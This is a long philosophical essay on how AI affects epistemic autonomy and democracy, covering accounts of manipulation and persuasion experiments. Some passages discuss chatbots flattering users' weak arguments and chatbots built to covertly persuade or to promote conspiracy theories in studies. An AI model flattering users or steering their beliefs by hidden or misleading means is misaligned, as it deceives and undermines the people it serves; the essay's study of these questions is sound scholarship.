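# Academic philosophers on AI, epistemic autonomy and democracy

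## What it means to think for oneself, and what counts as manipulation

Epistemic autonomy means governing one's own beliefs by choosing what to look into, whom to trust and what to conclude. Philosophers have long connected it with democracy, since people who vote, argue and hold officials accountable need opinions that are in some sense their own. Over roughly the past decade, some philosophers have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) puts both at risk through feeds that rank what people read, targeted campaign advertisements and, more recently, chatbots.

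Three of these philosophers see different dangers in AI. Mark Coeckelbergh, in *Why AI Undermines Democracy and What to Do About It* (2024), argues that AI weakens citizens' control over what they believe. Shannon Vallor, in *The AI Mirror* (2024), thinks people lose practical judgement and self-knowledge when they hand their decisions to machines built from records of past human behaviour. Seth Lazar focuses on unaccountable power over how people communicate. This is the theme of his Tanner Lectures at Stanford, which his research group, MINT Research, lists as a 2026 book, *The Algorithmic City*.

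All three need some idea of what thinking for oneself involves and of what it is to manipulate someone. Philosophers disagree about both.

### Governing one's beliefs

In a 1784 essay, Immanuel Kant called on readers to have the courage to use their own understanding. He described immaturity as the inability to do so without another person's guidance. Earlier philosophers had been stricter. According to *Introduction: Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy*, Descartes barred inquirers from relying on other people's ideas, and Locke denied that someone else's opinion gives us knowledge, even when it is true.

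Epistemic autonomy is easily confused with epistemic agency and personal autonomy. Epistemic agency, the term Coeckelbergh prefers, is the control a person has over forming and revising beliefs. A voter who could check a party's claims but repeats them out of habit has epistemic agency but not much epistemic autonomy. Personal autonomy concerns how one lives, so a prisoner can have little of it and still think freely. Someone at liberty can lack epistemic autonomy, for example if they spend years acting on beliefs that a fraudster planted.

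Thinking for oneself is different from being right. A person can think a question through with care and still get it wrong, and a brain implant could make its owner believe only true things without the owner having thought them through. J. Adam Carter, a philosopher at Glasgow, holds that the implanted beliefs would not even be knowledge, because knowledge must come about through the knower and not through the compulsion of an external device. Tweedt explains this view in *Autonomous knowledge*, a review of Carter's 2022 book of the same name.

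### The case against independence

The argument against equating autonomy with independence starts from the fact that people know many things only because others told them. They learn their date of birth from parents and documents, and they learn from scientists that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who tried to check this would still need instruments, statistics and trial reports that other people made. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy* project, which Carter runs with the Oxford philosopher Neil Levy, uses the more everyday examples of going to a doctor when sick or to a mechanic when the car breaks down, because they know more.

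If nearly all knowledge rests on testimony in this way, nobody can be self-reliant in the sense Descartes demanded. A further premise is that nobody should want to be, because for almost any question someone else is better placed to answer it. A layperson who "does their own research" on vaccines, for example, will usually do worse than one who listens to immunologists. In *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) accordingly reject both the extreme and weak versions of epistemic egoism, which is roughly the view that one's own faculties deserve a basic trust that other people's do not.

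This second premise is easier to attack. Someone could grant that dependence is unavoidable and still think it a pity, much as needing sleep is a pity. The examples that support the premise are also nearly all about facts. The Uehiro Oxford Institute project notes that deferring to others about values seems far more troubling, as when someone believes on an expert's word that individual welfare should give way to the community, rather than that vaccines are safe. The premise therefore holds for questions with recognised experts but gets weaker as questions become more about how to live.

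The conclusion drawn from the two premises is that autonomy must lie in how a person governs their reliance on others. The premises alone don't establish this, because one could also conclude from them that epistemic autonomy is not worth having. (Levy published a paper called *Against Intellectual Autonomy* in 2024.) Cardiff University's *Socializing Intellectual Autonomy* (2020) supports the first conclusion by distinguishing regulating one's own thinking from doing without the efforts of others. A company director who delegates the accounts still runs the company, provided the director chooses the accountant carefully and would notice if the figures stopped making sense. *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* uses much the same picture, of a good "epistemic executive" who relies on others when appropriate but does not shirk intellectual work.

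Carter and Levy defend a stronger conclusion in *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, an open-access book that MIT Press published in October 2026. According to the summary in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'How We Govern Our Minds Through Others'*, they argue that the kind of epistemic autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people, tools and technology. They call autonomy "scaffolded" because it needs outside supports, as a building under construction does, both to develop and to operate. These supports can include information, maps, calculators and frank friends. The idea alone does not settle when a support starts to govern a person's mind. The Oxford and Glasgow project lists that as an open problem, since a helpful environment can gradually become a paternalistic one.

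Bracker and van Woudenberg argue that epistemic autonomy has four typical features, each a matter of degree: figuring things out oneself, trusting others with good reason, forming beliefs without bypassing one's own cognitive competences, and believing conscientiously. They give the example of Agnes, who uses Grammarly, a program that corrects prose. At nine years old she can't judge the corrections, so her autonomy is minimal. Her autonomy stays high when she uses the same software as a professional editor, because she can then judge its corrections. They also describe "autonomy self-deception", in which people keep up the illusion of competence while becoming dependent. Unlike Carter and Levy, they count figuring things out oneself as one of the four features, so heavy reliance always reduces autonomy somewhat, even when it is wise.

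### A doctor, a consent form and a ballot

A patient who follows a doctor's advice to have an operation fails to think for themselves if that requires independence. The patient may do well on the scaffolded and graded accounts, because they have good reason to trust someone with training and a licence, but only if they defer to the doctor on the medical facts alone. If the doctor also decides how much pain an extra year of life is worth, the patient has given up a judgement that medical training doesn't cover.

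Suppose a patient asks a chatbot to explain a consent form for surgery. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, argue that a well-designed language model could increase the patient's autonomy by making the information easier to follow, helping patients work out what they value, and adapting the process to their culture. The first claim seems right, since a patient who understands what a one-in-two-hundred risk means can ask the surgeon better questions. Help with values is more delicate, and Allen and colleagues themselves raise the problem of whether the resulting choice is authentic. *Epistemic Autonomy & LLM-Enhanced Deliberation* (2026), a conference paper, describes one risk, which is that people may too quickly adopt the other party's wording as the true expression of their own thought. A patient who reads "you seem to value independence over length of life"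 may agree mainly because the sentence is well put.

The hardest case is the voter who asks a chatbot which of two tax plans would leave low earners better off, gets the correct answer, and votes on it without looking at the reasons. Like the patient who followed the doctor, this voter didn't work out the answer, and the two are in much the same position if the voter has solid grounds for thinking the chatbot reliable on tax. But without the reasons, the voter can't tell whether the answer still holds once a party amends its plan, and has no argument to offer a neighbour who disagrees. The same conference paper lists taking part in joint endeavours among the abilities that make up epistemic autonomy, along with managing one's own epistemic affairs and resisting interference. A patient can mostly do without the first of these, but a citizen can't, at least if democracy involves more than counting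 votes.

### Whether relying on AI is a different kind of reliance

None of these accounts implies that relying on AI is objectionable in itself. To argue that it is, a critic has to show that relying on AI differs from relying on people, and there are three plausible grounds for saying so.

Users of the same AI system share its errors. Suppose 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. This is an instance of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If all 101 copy one source that is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority will also be right only 60 per cent of the time. Textbooks and national broadcasters already spread their mistakes widely, but the problem may grow considerably when people ask one model the questions they used to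 take to different people, such as colleagues, librarians and relatives.

Another ground is that AI systems have owners with interests. Newspapers do too, and some doctors take money from drug companies, so this kind of bias isn't new, but it is harder for outsiders to catch in a chatbot. Newspaper readers can compare two front pages, whereas a company can change a chatbot's answers for all its users overnight, and each user sees only their own conversation.

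The lack of anyone to hold to account comes nearest to making reliance on a chatbot different in kind from reliance on a person. A doctor who tells a patient that an operation is safe vouches for it, and the patient can complain or sue. No one vouches for a chatbot's answer in this way. People reasonably rely on thermometers without anyone vouching for each reading, because someone has tested them and a manufacturer answers for the faults. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point about AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its record seems to justify believing its next prediction, even though its workings are opaque. No such record is likely to exist for questions about a tax plan, partly because people dispute what the right answers would be. Bracker and van Woudenberg sensibly advise users to calibrate their trust, but users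 can calibrate only against errors they are able to discover. Liability rules and outside testing could fill some of the gap, and those are matters for institutions more than for individuals.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Relying on a system whose owner has aims that differ from the user's also makes manipulation possible. In most of this debate, manipulation means influence that wrongs a person by compromising their reasoning or choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, distinguishes it from both rational persuasion and coercion. Philosophers agree on little beyond that, and some prefer to define manipulation neutrally and then ask whether it is wrong.

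Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting and exploiting a vulnerability. Influence is covert when the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, are open. Deception, on this account, is one type of manipulation, and others work through desires, emotions or mental shortcuts. The account fits the feeling of having been tricked, but it has trouble with nagging and guilt trips, which are usually obvious to the target. Susser and colleagues reply that an influence people know about becomes an ordinary part of their deliberation, and that an open guilt trip is probably a failed attempt at a hidden one.

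Robert Noggle defines manipulation by the state of mind the manipulator tries to produce. In a 1996 paper he proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that manipulating people means trying to make theirs fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it fixes on something of minor relevance. Iago does all of this to Othello. Nagging is a difficult case for this theory too, because a nagged parent may have no false beliefs. In 2025 Noggle widened the theory into what he calls the Mistake Account, which says that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, and that this is also a mistake. Shlomo Cohen, who has written a rival book, questions whether pressure works that way.

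Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden. His example is Zaire, a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and why, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk adds an argument that does not depend on intuitions about Zaire. If manipulation had to be hidden, a trick would stop being manipulation once the target saw through it. Whether a salesman manipulates would then depend on how alert the customer is, and the obvious policy would be to educate customers and leave salesmen alone.

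On Klenk's own definition, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a particular method, without caring whether that method reveals to the person whatever reasons there may be for doing so. A parent who bribes a toddler to put on a coat knows there is a good reason to wear it, but doesn't choose the bribe to show the toddler that reason. Klenk accepts that parents therefore manipulate their children, often permissibly. He first called this disregard "carelessness" but later changed the term to "indifference" because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the earlier word made schemers sound lazy.

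Lazar's definition of manipulation is the broadest. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he defines it as any use of communication to influence people's decisions in ways that compromise their autonomous agency. He explicitly includes the "perhaps-unintended manipulation of whole populations", for example when social media platforms add to affective polarisation, the growing dislike between rival political camps. But a definition that doesn't require a manipulator may describe a harm accurately and still leave it unclear who has wronged whom.

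### Running the accounts on four cases

A campaign might infer from a woman's browsing that she fears burglary and show her an alarming clip about crime. Susser and colleagues would call this manipulation as long as she doesn't know why she is seeing the clip, so plainly telling her the reason would end it. For Noggle, it matters whether the campaign intends to make her more afraid than the facts warrant. For Klenk, it matters how the campaign chose the clip. If staff chose it only because it tested best, showing it would still be manipulation even if she were told why she was seeing it. Lazar's test is the effect on her capacity to decide. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) point out that such a campaign also conceals what it tells other people. She might well resist if she knew that her neighbour was getting a conflicting message.

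The accounts disagree more sharply about a recommender system whose designers want people to keep watching and have no political aim, but whose users despise the other party after some months. Nobody intended the contempt, so on the views of Susser and colleagues, Noggle, and Klenk, nobody manipulated users into it. The designers may still have manipulated users into staying on the site, which they did intend. On Lazar's view, producing the contempt can count as manipulation too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out several ways to deal with software that finds manipulative methods by trial and error. One could drop the requirement of intent, use "manipulation" in a looser sense, or blame designers who took too little care. The last seems the most useful, because it holds people responsible without attributing intentions to the software.

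Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, lists flattery among the ordinary forms of manipulation. A chatbot that praises a weak argument leaves its user with a false belief and misplaced pride, the faults Noggle describes. But his theory also requires an attempt to produce those faults, and the flattery may be a by-product of training on ratings from users who like praise. Klenk's account handles this case better, since flattery is manipulative on his account if the developer wanted customers to return and didn't care whether the praise gave them any reason to. For Susser and colleagues, the answer depends largely on whether the company knew about the flattery and kept quiet.

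The last case is a chatbot that announces it will argue for a carbon tax and then cites only true facts. Susser and colleagues would class this as persuasion. By Noggle's standard for attention, it might still be manipulation, because a selection of truths can make a minor consideration look like the main one. On Klenk's definition, the operators were manipulating if they chose whichever facts moved people and would have used falsehoods or music had those worked better, even though every user came away with real reasons. On Lazar's definition, the verdict again depends on whether the users' agency suffered, and it may not have. Experiments on AI persuasion, which matter to Coeckelbergh's argument, can measure how far such a chatbot moves opinion, but they can't show which of these verdicts is correct.

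Showing that someone was manipulated also does not show that they lost autonomy. Susser and colleagues treat loss of autonomy as the central harm of manipulation. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so the claim that online manipulation reduces autonomy needs its own evidence. The reply's logic is right, since one successful trick takes away some control over one decision but leaves most people about as able to run their intellectual lives as before.

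### From single interactions to structures

Benn and Lazar think critics of automated influence have focused on individual interactions when they should have looked at their combined effects, which may be cause for alarm even if each single trick does limited damage. By automated influence they mean using AI to gather and analyse people's data and then to target those people with interventions that shape their behaviour. An interactional objection concerns what one party does to another, and rests on claims that each person can make individually. A structural objection concerns the combined effects of millions of such interactions, including who ends up with power and knowledge.

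Benn and Lazar consider privacy, exploitation and manipulation in turn, and each time find the structural objection stronger than the individual one. Users and websites jointly produce the data on users' clicks, so a user has no natural right to sole control over it, but the pooled data lets a few companies learn an extraordinary amount about everyone else. One person's data is worth almost nothing, so it is hard to call it exploitative to offer a free email account in exchange. But users collectively have handed over what Benn and Lazar call the "means of prediction", on terms they would have refused if they could have bargained together.

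Benn and Lazar argue that manipulation is a graver wrong the more likely it is to succeed and the worse the choice it leads to. Online advertising rarely changes any given person's mind, and one person's vote almost never decides an election, so each individual usually has only a slight complaint. But an advertisement that changes one vote in 500 shifts 10,000 votes when five million people see it. Benn and Lazar call this stochastic manipulation, and they worry that it lets a few people steer whole populations. It does damage even when it fails, because citizens who believe that their opponents are being manipulated stop arguing with them in good faith, and only the companies have the data to show whether the belief is true.

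This argument looks vulnerable in two places. Benn and Lazar hold that a manipulator with a small chance of success shows each target less disrespect, but someone who sends five million messages can be practically certain of manipulating somebody, and it isn't obvious why that person has less to complain about. Their evidence that the effects on individuals are weak also comes from studies of advertising, and a chatbot that talks with one person at length may be much more effective than a banner ad. The more effective it is, the stronger the individual complaint. The structural complaint would remain, since the same few companies would own the chatbots.

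Structural objections are also harder to act on. A person wronged by a trick can demand redress whatever anyone else thinks, but nobody has an individual right to a particular distribution of power, so a society has to decide together which one it wants. The most direct remedy is for platforms to promote accurate material over engaging material. Benn and Lazar see no other way to repair public debate, but this would give the same unaccountable companies more authority over what people read.

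## Control over one's beliefs, Coeckelbergh's case that AI undermines democracy

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, starts with how much control individual citizens have over their own beliefs, whereas Benn and Lazar look for harm in who ends up with power. He set out his argument in *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* (2022), included it in his 2024 book, and developed it in two 2025 papers, *AI and Epistemic Agency* and *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*.

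Coeckelbergh argues that democracy, if it is more than a procedure for picking leaders, needs citizens who form their own political beliefs and can revise them, and that AI, as companies and governments now use it, makes this harder. On this view, affected citizens keep their rights to vote and speak but can't make full use of them. Most of the dispute is about whether AI makes forming and revising beliefs harder, and compared with what.

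### Thin and thick democracy

Coeckelbergh calls a conception of democracy thin if it requires citizens only to vote for representatives every few years, and thick if it requires them to take part directly. Jürgen Habermas and Chantal Mouffe both hold thick conceptions, but Habermas wants citizens to reason together in public, whereas Mouffe sees politics as a contest between opponents who may never agree. Coeckelbergh sides with deliberation, and said in an interview, Rudolphina's *"Why AI Undermines Democracy" by Mark Coeckelbergh* (2024), that everyone should be able to join in discussing how to work towards the common good.

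Coeckelbergh calls what such citizens make together a common world. In the book review *Mark Coeckelbergh Wants "Democratic AI" to Build a Common World*, Ahn quotes page 96 on democracy as participation in, and co-creation of, that world. On page 46, Coeckelbergh complains that public opinion is turning into "a collection of private opinions". For example, ten thousand residents may each read a different account of a school closure in their own feed, then vote on it without having discussed it.

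Coeckelbergh thinks the argument holds for thin democracy too, because a brainwashed voter has no real say even in a simple election. A follower of the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who in 1942 described democracy as a method of choosing between competing elites, could disagree. Elections might still remove bad rulers peacefully when much of the electorate votes on opinions that aren't its own. But that works only if rival parties do the manipulating and their effects roughly cancel out. If the government does most of it, elections may no longer remove anyone from power.

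### What keeps Claire from changing her mind

To show how AI interferes with belief, Coeckelbergh borrows an example that the philosopher Patrick Bondy used to discuss whether people can choose what they believe. In the example, Claire is white, grew up among racists and came to believe that white people are superior. She later learns that no scientific evidence supports this. Coeckelbergh imagines her on social media and asks what would make the belief harder to drop.

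Someone might manipulate a person's beliefs directly. A racist political group, for example, can use AI to single her out by her online behaviour and send her propaganda, or mislead her until she can't tell what is true. Coeckelbergh's real example is Cambridge Analytica, which used Facebook data to target voters by personality type for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The case shows that a campaign tried to manipulate voters, but not that it succeeded.

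Coeckelbergh adopts C. Thi Nguyen's definitions of epistemic bubbles and echo chambers. An epistemic bubble is a social setting from which relevant voices are missing, perhaps by accident. In an echo chamber, members have learned to distrust outside voices. One good article on human genetics might help Claire if she is only in a bubble, but in an echo chamber she would read it as proof that scientists lie. Coeckelbergh accepts that advising people to read more widely may fail for this reason.

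Claire may come across accurate statistics showing that white people in her country are more successful, and take them as support for her belief even though they don't explain the difference. Because search engines and feeds deliver such correlations in seconds, while research into causes takes work to find and understand, correlation becomes the default kind of knowledge.

This is the least convincing of the three mechanisms. In Coeckelbergh's other example, a search about COVID-19 leads to conspiracy theories because people who search for COVID-19 tend to believe them. The software uses that correlation to choose what to show, and the reader may never see a statistic. Unlike a table of incomes, a chatbot can also answer when Claire asks what explains the gap.

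Claire still has the capacity for epistemic agency. She is free to change her mind, and in Coeckelbergh's version she wants to, but she has trouble exercising that capacity because keeping the belief takes no effort and revising it takes a lot. He compares her situation to nudging, steering people by arranging their options, as when a supermarket puts snacks near the checkout. The belief is also part of her identity, so giving it up means telling a different story about herself.

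Because Coeckelbergh distinguishes having a capacity from exercising it, he does not have to claim that algorithms control minds. But his claim is then one of degree, and it needs a baseline for comparison. Claire learned racism from her neighbours before she learned it from any feed. In a small town in 1950 she would have heard the same views, perhaps with no library that stocked opposing ones. Coeckelbergh grants that bubbles are old and says that AI makes their effect faster and broader. Whether AI also makes them harder to leave is an empirical question, and he describes his own contribution as conceptual.

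### What language models add

*LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* extends the argument to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and lists five risks. Models produce falsehoods, either by accident or because a campaign wants them. People may become unsure whether anything is true. Polarised groups may each settle on their own truth. Some people may stop caring about truth, encouraged by models that produce plausible text whether or not it is accurate. Finally, public knowledge may get stuck in the past.

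Coeckelbergh uses two terms for this fifth worry. "Epistemic anachronism", which he takes from the media scholar John Wihbey, means that a model trained on old texts keeps returning old ideas and preferences as if they were current. "Epistemic incest" is his own phrase for a loop in which models draw only on their training data and earlier models' output, so no new opinions or arguments come in. Democracies need to notice when citizens change their minds, and they also need knowledge that people seldom write down, such as a gut feeling that a neighbourhood is getting worse.

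Chatbots that search the web can find today's news, which weakens the charge of anachronism. The loop is harder to dismiss, because AI is writing a growing share of the web's text. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9 per cent of newly published US news articles.

Coeckelbergh is less convincing when he says that language models are made to convince "without including any aim to produce the truth". Earlier in the same paper he says that developers generally do intend their models to give true answers. A fairer complaint is that the models sometimes give false answers that look just like true ones because they are equally fluent.

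### Hidden influence and open argument

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) bears directly on the claim about manipulation. It reports four studies with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first study, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and averaged eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat unrelated to politics, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

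Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. To find the source of AI's advantage, Hackenburg and colleagues limited its replies to human length and speed, and it then did no better than debaters who had trained against it. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

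These participants knew that someone was trying to persuade them, or could easily tell. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion that people weren't supposed to notice. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the one open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

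Open argument therefore moved people roughly ten times as far as hidden influence did, measured in standard deviations. This is a problem for the view that the main danger is a machine that steers people without their knowledge, but less of a problem for democracy. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Someone who changes their mind after hearing a good argument has exercised epistemic agency, and Claire might even ask a chatbot to argue with her.

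The hidden chatbot may have had a weak effect partly because it had to wait for its subject to come up and so seldom got to argue. A chatbot in ordinary use would probably face the same limit, but a company could try to persuade people on many subjects at once and for years. Benn and Lazar also point out that a tiny average effect can matter across a whole electorate. And much of the influence Coeckelbergh fears is open. The propaganda that reaches Claire is overtly racist, and only the reason she gets it is concealed.

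Open argument can also be dishonest. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran experiments with 3,996 Americans. They told language models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief, and instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. People may not be able to check the reasons a model shows them, especially when they receive 294 words at once.

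Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the effects seen in studies have appeared in real politics. AI persuasion could weaken citizens' control over their beliefs, but nobody has yet shown it doing so on a scale that would undermine an election.

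### Deliberation as the standard

Measuring how far opinions move doesn't show whether the change was good. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing chatbots' influence with that of a deliberative poll, a standard that suits Coeckelbergh's thick democracy well. In these polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses policies in small groups and questions competing experts. Organisers record the participants' opinions before and after. If chatbots move opinions in the same direction as this process does, their influence is at least not obviously harmful.

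The researchers took 65 proposals from four earlier American polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting rules and chatbots themselves. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six leading models, three quarters about the proposals and the rest about travel. After the policy conversations, opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls. The travel conversations produced no such pattern, so merely using a chatbot didn't cause the shift.

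Deliberation had reduced polarisation, narrowing the gap between Democrats and Republicans by about 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but the chatbot conversations left the gap practically unchanged. The overall spread of opinion rose by about 0.1, though the difference from the travel group fell just short of statistical significance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may flatter users more than political opponents would, but they didn't test this.

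This is fairly encouraging for the quality of individual beliefs, but less so for a common world. Someone can reach the same conclusion as a citizens' meeting would have, without hearing a neighbour explain why they disagree. The researchers also acknowledge that matching results don't prove that people reached them in the same way.

### Separate bubbles or one big one

In the 2022 paper, Coeckelbergh makes this part of his argument conditional on bubbles being real and effective, and he cites research that casts doubt on this. Elizabeth Dubois and Grant Blank, for example, argued that people interested in politics can draw on many different media, which limits the effect of echo chambers. Other researchers he cites saw signs that people were becoming less polarised.

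That research predates chatbots that remember each user. Marchal and colleagues warn that highly personalised AI agents could create "epistemic silos" by leaving out whatever seems too complex, upsetting or irrelevant for the user. But this is a forecast, and Coeckelbergh offers no measurements of his own showing that bubbles trap ordinary citizens.

Other critics fear the reverse, that everyone will end up thinking alike. Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, argue that models trained mostly on English-language, Western text treat the majority's way of thinking as normal. Minority outlooks are present in the training data but rarely shape the answers. In their example, a religious school adopts an AI-assisted curriculum and, with it, a habit of secular Western reasoning. They think this also narrows democratic debate, which needs different ways of understanding a problem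 as well as different opinions about it. Users can ask for a Catholic or Confucian answer, but they have to think of doing so.

*DeliberationBench* gives this worry some support, because the six models influenced people in very similar ways despite coming from different companies. But similar influence need not make people agree. If every model moves everyone half a point towards solar power, the average changes but the disagreements stay as wide as before. The result would be closer to the shared errors that undermine Condorcet's theorem than to everyone holding the same opinion. Both fears can also be justified at once, if people keep their opposing conclusions but draw on the same few arguments.

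Fixing one of these problems could worsen the other. A single trusted assistant that showed everyone the same balanced summary would break up bubbles, but the whole country would then depend on that assistant's standard of balance.

### AI as a guard against deception

AI might also strengthen people's control over their beliefs. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, describe future AI agents as a possible "epistemic backstop" that could flag fallacies and factual errors in political speech as people encounter them. For example, a voter watching a debate could learn within seconds that a quoted crime figure was ten years old. Such agents could also help a layperson question a lawyer or doctor by explaining jargon and pointing out conflicts of interest.

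Coeckelbergh (2022) argues that once people know any video may be fake, they stop trusting their own eyes, and may feel a kind of "epistemic shame" before machines that are better than they are at deceiving and at detecting deception. People then need machines, or the experts who run those machines, to tell them what is real. He thinks this could lead to technocracy (rule by experts) and potentially to totalitarianism.

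Coeckelbergh moves too quickly from fact-checking to totalitarianism, since on Carter and Levy's scaffolded view of autonomy, such help can make people more autonomous. The danger depends on whether users can compare several independent checkers and find out when one is wrong. Marchal and colleagues are optimistic only if AI systems reliably support accuracy and critical reasoning. They also warn that dependence on AI could weaken users' reasoning, and cite Coeckelbergh on why this matters for democracy.

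### Democratic AI and its critics

Coeckelbergh's book calls for "democratic AI" rather than for abandoning the technology. Developers would design it from the start to support public discussion, inform citizens and show them different perspectives. He says AI should help people "build a common world" and work towards the common good (p. 87, quoted in Ahn). He doubts that companies will build such AI voluntarily while they profit from the present arrangement, so he also wants regulation.

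His other main remedy is education that teaches the limits of statistics and gives people practice in doubting and revising their beliefs. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion (2026)* suggests that even modest teaching can help. But people who learn to resist persuasion may also resist accurate corrections. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party made the conversation 28 per cent less persuasive, even though the model was correcting a mistake. Lessons that only make people suspicious could therefore entrench Claire's racism.

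He also wants lasting institutions that bring experts, politicians and citizens together. In the *Rudolphina* interview he imagines them meeting with technology leaders, helped by professional mediators. Ahn objects that this doesn't resolve the tension between expertise and democracy. Citizens are supposed to define the common good and experts to put it into practice, but the two jobs are hard to separate. An engineer who programs a feed to show opposing views must decide which views count as opposing and how extreme they may be, and those are political decisions. Coeckelbergh acknowledges that his proposal needs more work on this point.

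Pieper, in *Book Review- Why AI Undermines Democracy and What to do About It*, finds the book short of case studies and data. The persuasion experiments now fill part of that gap, though they support Coeckelbergh less than he might have hoped. Ahn's other criticism is that Coeckelbergh mentions platform cooperatives and public ownership of infrastructure without endorsing any economic model. Ahn sees this partly as healthy restraint, but it is still a serious omission, because Coeckelbergh blames profit for the failure of self-regulation. If he is right, he needs to settle whether regulation can change how companies behave or whether someone else has to own the platforms.

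## Practical judgement and self-knowledge, Vallor's "The AI Mirror"

In Coeckelbergh's example, Claire could still change her mind but found it hard. Shannon Vallor, who holds a chair in the ethics of data and AI at the University of Edinburgh, thinks people could lose the ability itself. She is concerned with practical wisdom, Aristotle's *phronesis*, the ability to judge well what to do in a particular case. A nurse who knows the rules on visiting hours still needs it to decide whether to let in a dying patient's brother at midnight. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor argues that people gain this judgement by using it, and that they are now letting machines make many of the decisions in which they would use it.

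### What the mirror reflects

Vallor writes about systems trained on records of human behaviour, including language models and software that ranks job applicants or advises on parole. She compares them to mirrors because they return an image of human thinking without doing any thinking themselves. The image is also selective, because it can show only what somebody recorded. In a passage quoted by Hudson (2025) in *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, she writes that the records contain too much English text and too much data from young, white men in the Northern Hemisphere.

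People can mistake a reflection for another mind, as Narcissus did in Ovid's poem. Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, recalls Vallor's modern example, the Google engineer who declared in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. People can also take the reflection as a guide to who they are and what they can become. Erhardt Graeff, in *The AI Mirror book review* (2025), gives the example of a TikTok feed, which a user may come to see as a fair portrait of themselves even though it mixes their choices with unconscious habits and the company's adjustments.

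Vallor's mirror metaphor combines three claims that could be true or false independently. The first is that AI doesn't think. The second is that AI projects the past onto the future. Vallor takes this from the researcher Abeba Birhane, and writes that AI mirrors are "literally built to conserve the patterns of the past". This worries her because climate change and political instability require ways of living that nobody has yet recorded. She asks whether anyone would climb an unfamiliar mountain while looking into a mirror that points backwards. The third claim is that people who defer to AI get worse at judging for themselves.

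### The argument from practice

In a passage quoted in the magazine Comment, Vallor writes that "we acquire virtues by doing." Someone learns to be fair, for instance, by dividing things among people who complain when the division is unfair. If software makes such decisions, people get less practice and their judgement weakens, which Vallor calls moral deskilling. This could happen even if the software decided well every time, so it is different from being misled.

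Practice in this sense usually involves other people. Christina Hendricks, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, explains in *AI & relationships* that Vallor borrows the phrase "space of reasons" from Wilfrid Sellars. People in that space can hear, offer and weigh reasons, typically with others. A loan officer who receives only a credit score can't debate the reasons behind it and can explain little to the applicant. Vallor thinks this space is shrinking as people rely on opaque automated decisions.

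She then moves from individuals to whole societies, using the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea of autofabrication, the task of making ourselves. Unlike beavers, which build the dams beavers have always built, people have to decide what kind of life they are building for. Ortega held that technology helps people carry out their projects but can't supply the final aims, which he called "pretechnical". So a society that lost the capacity to judge could keep improving its tools but would struggle to choose new aims, and would probably keep pursuing the old ones found in its records.

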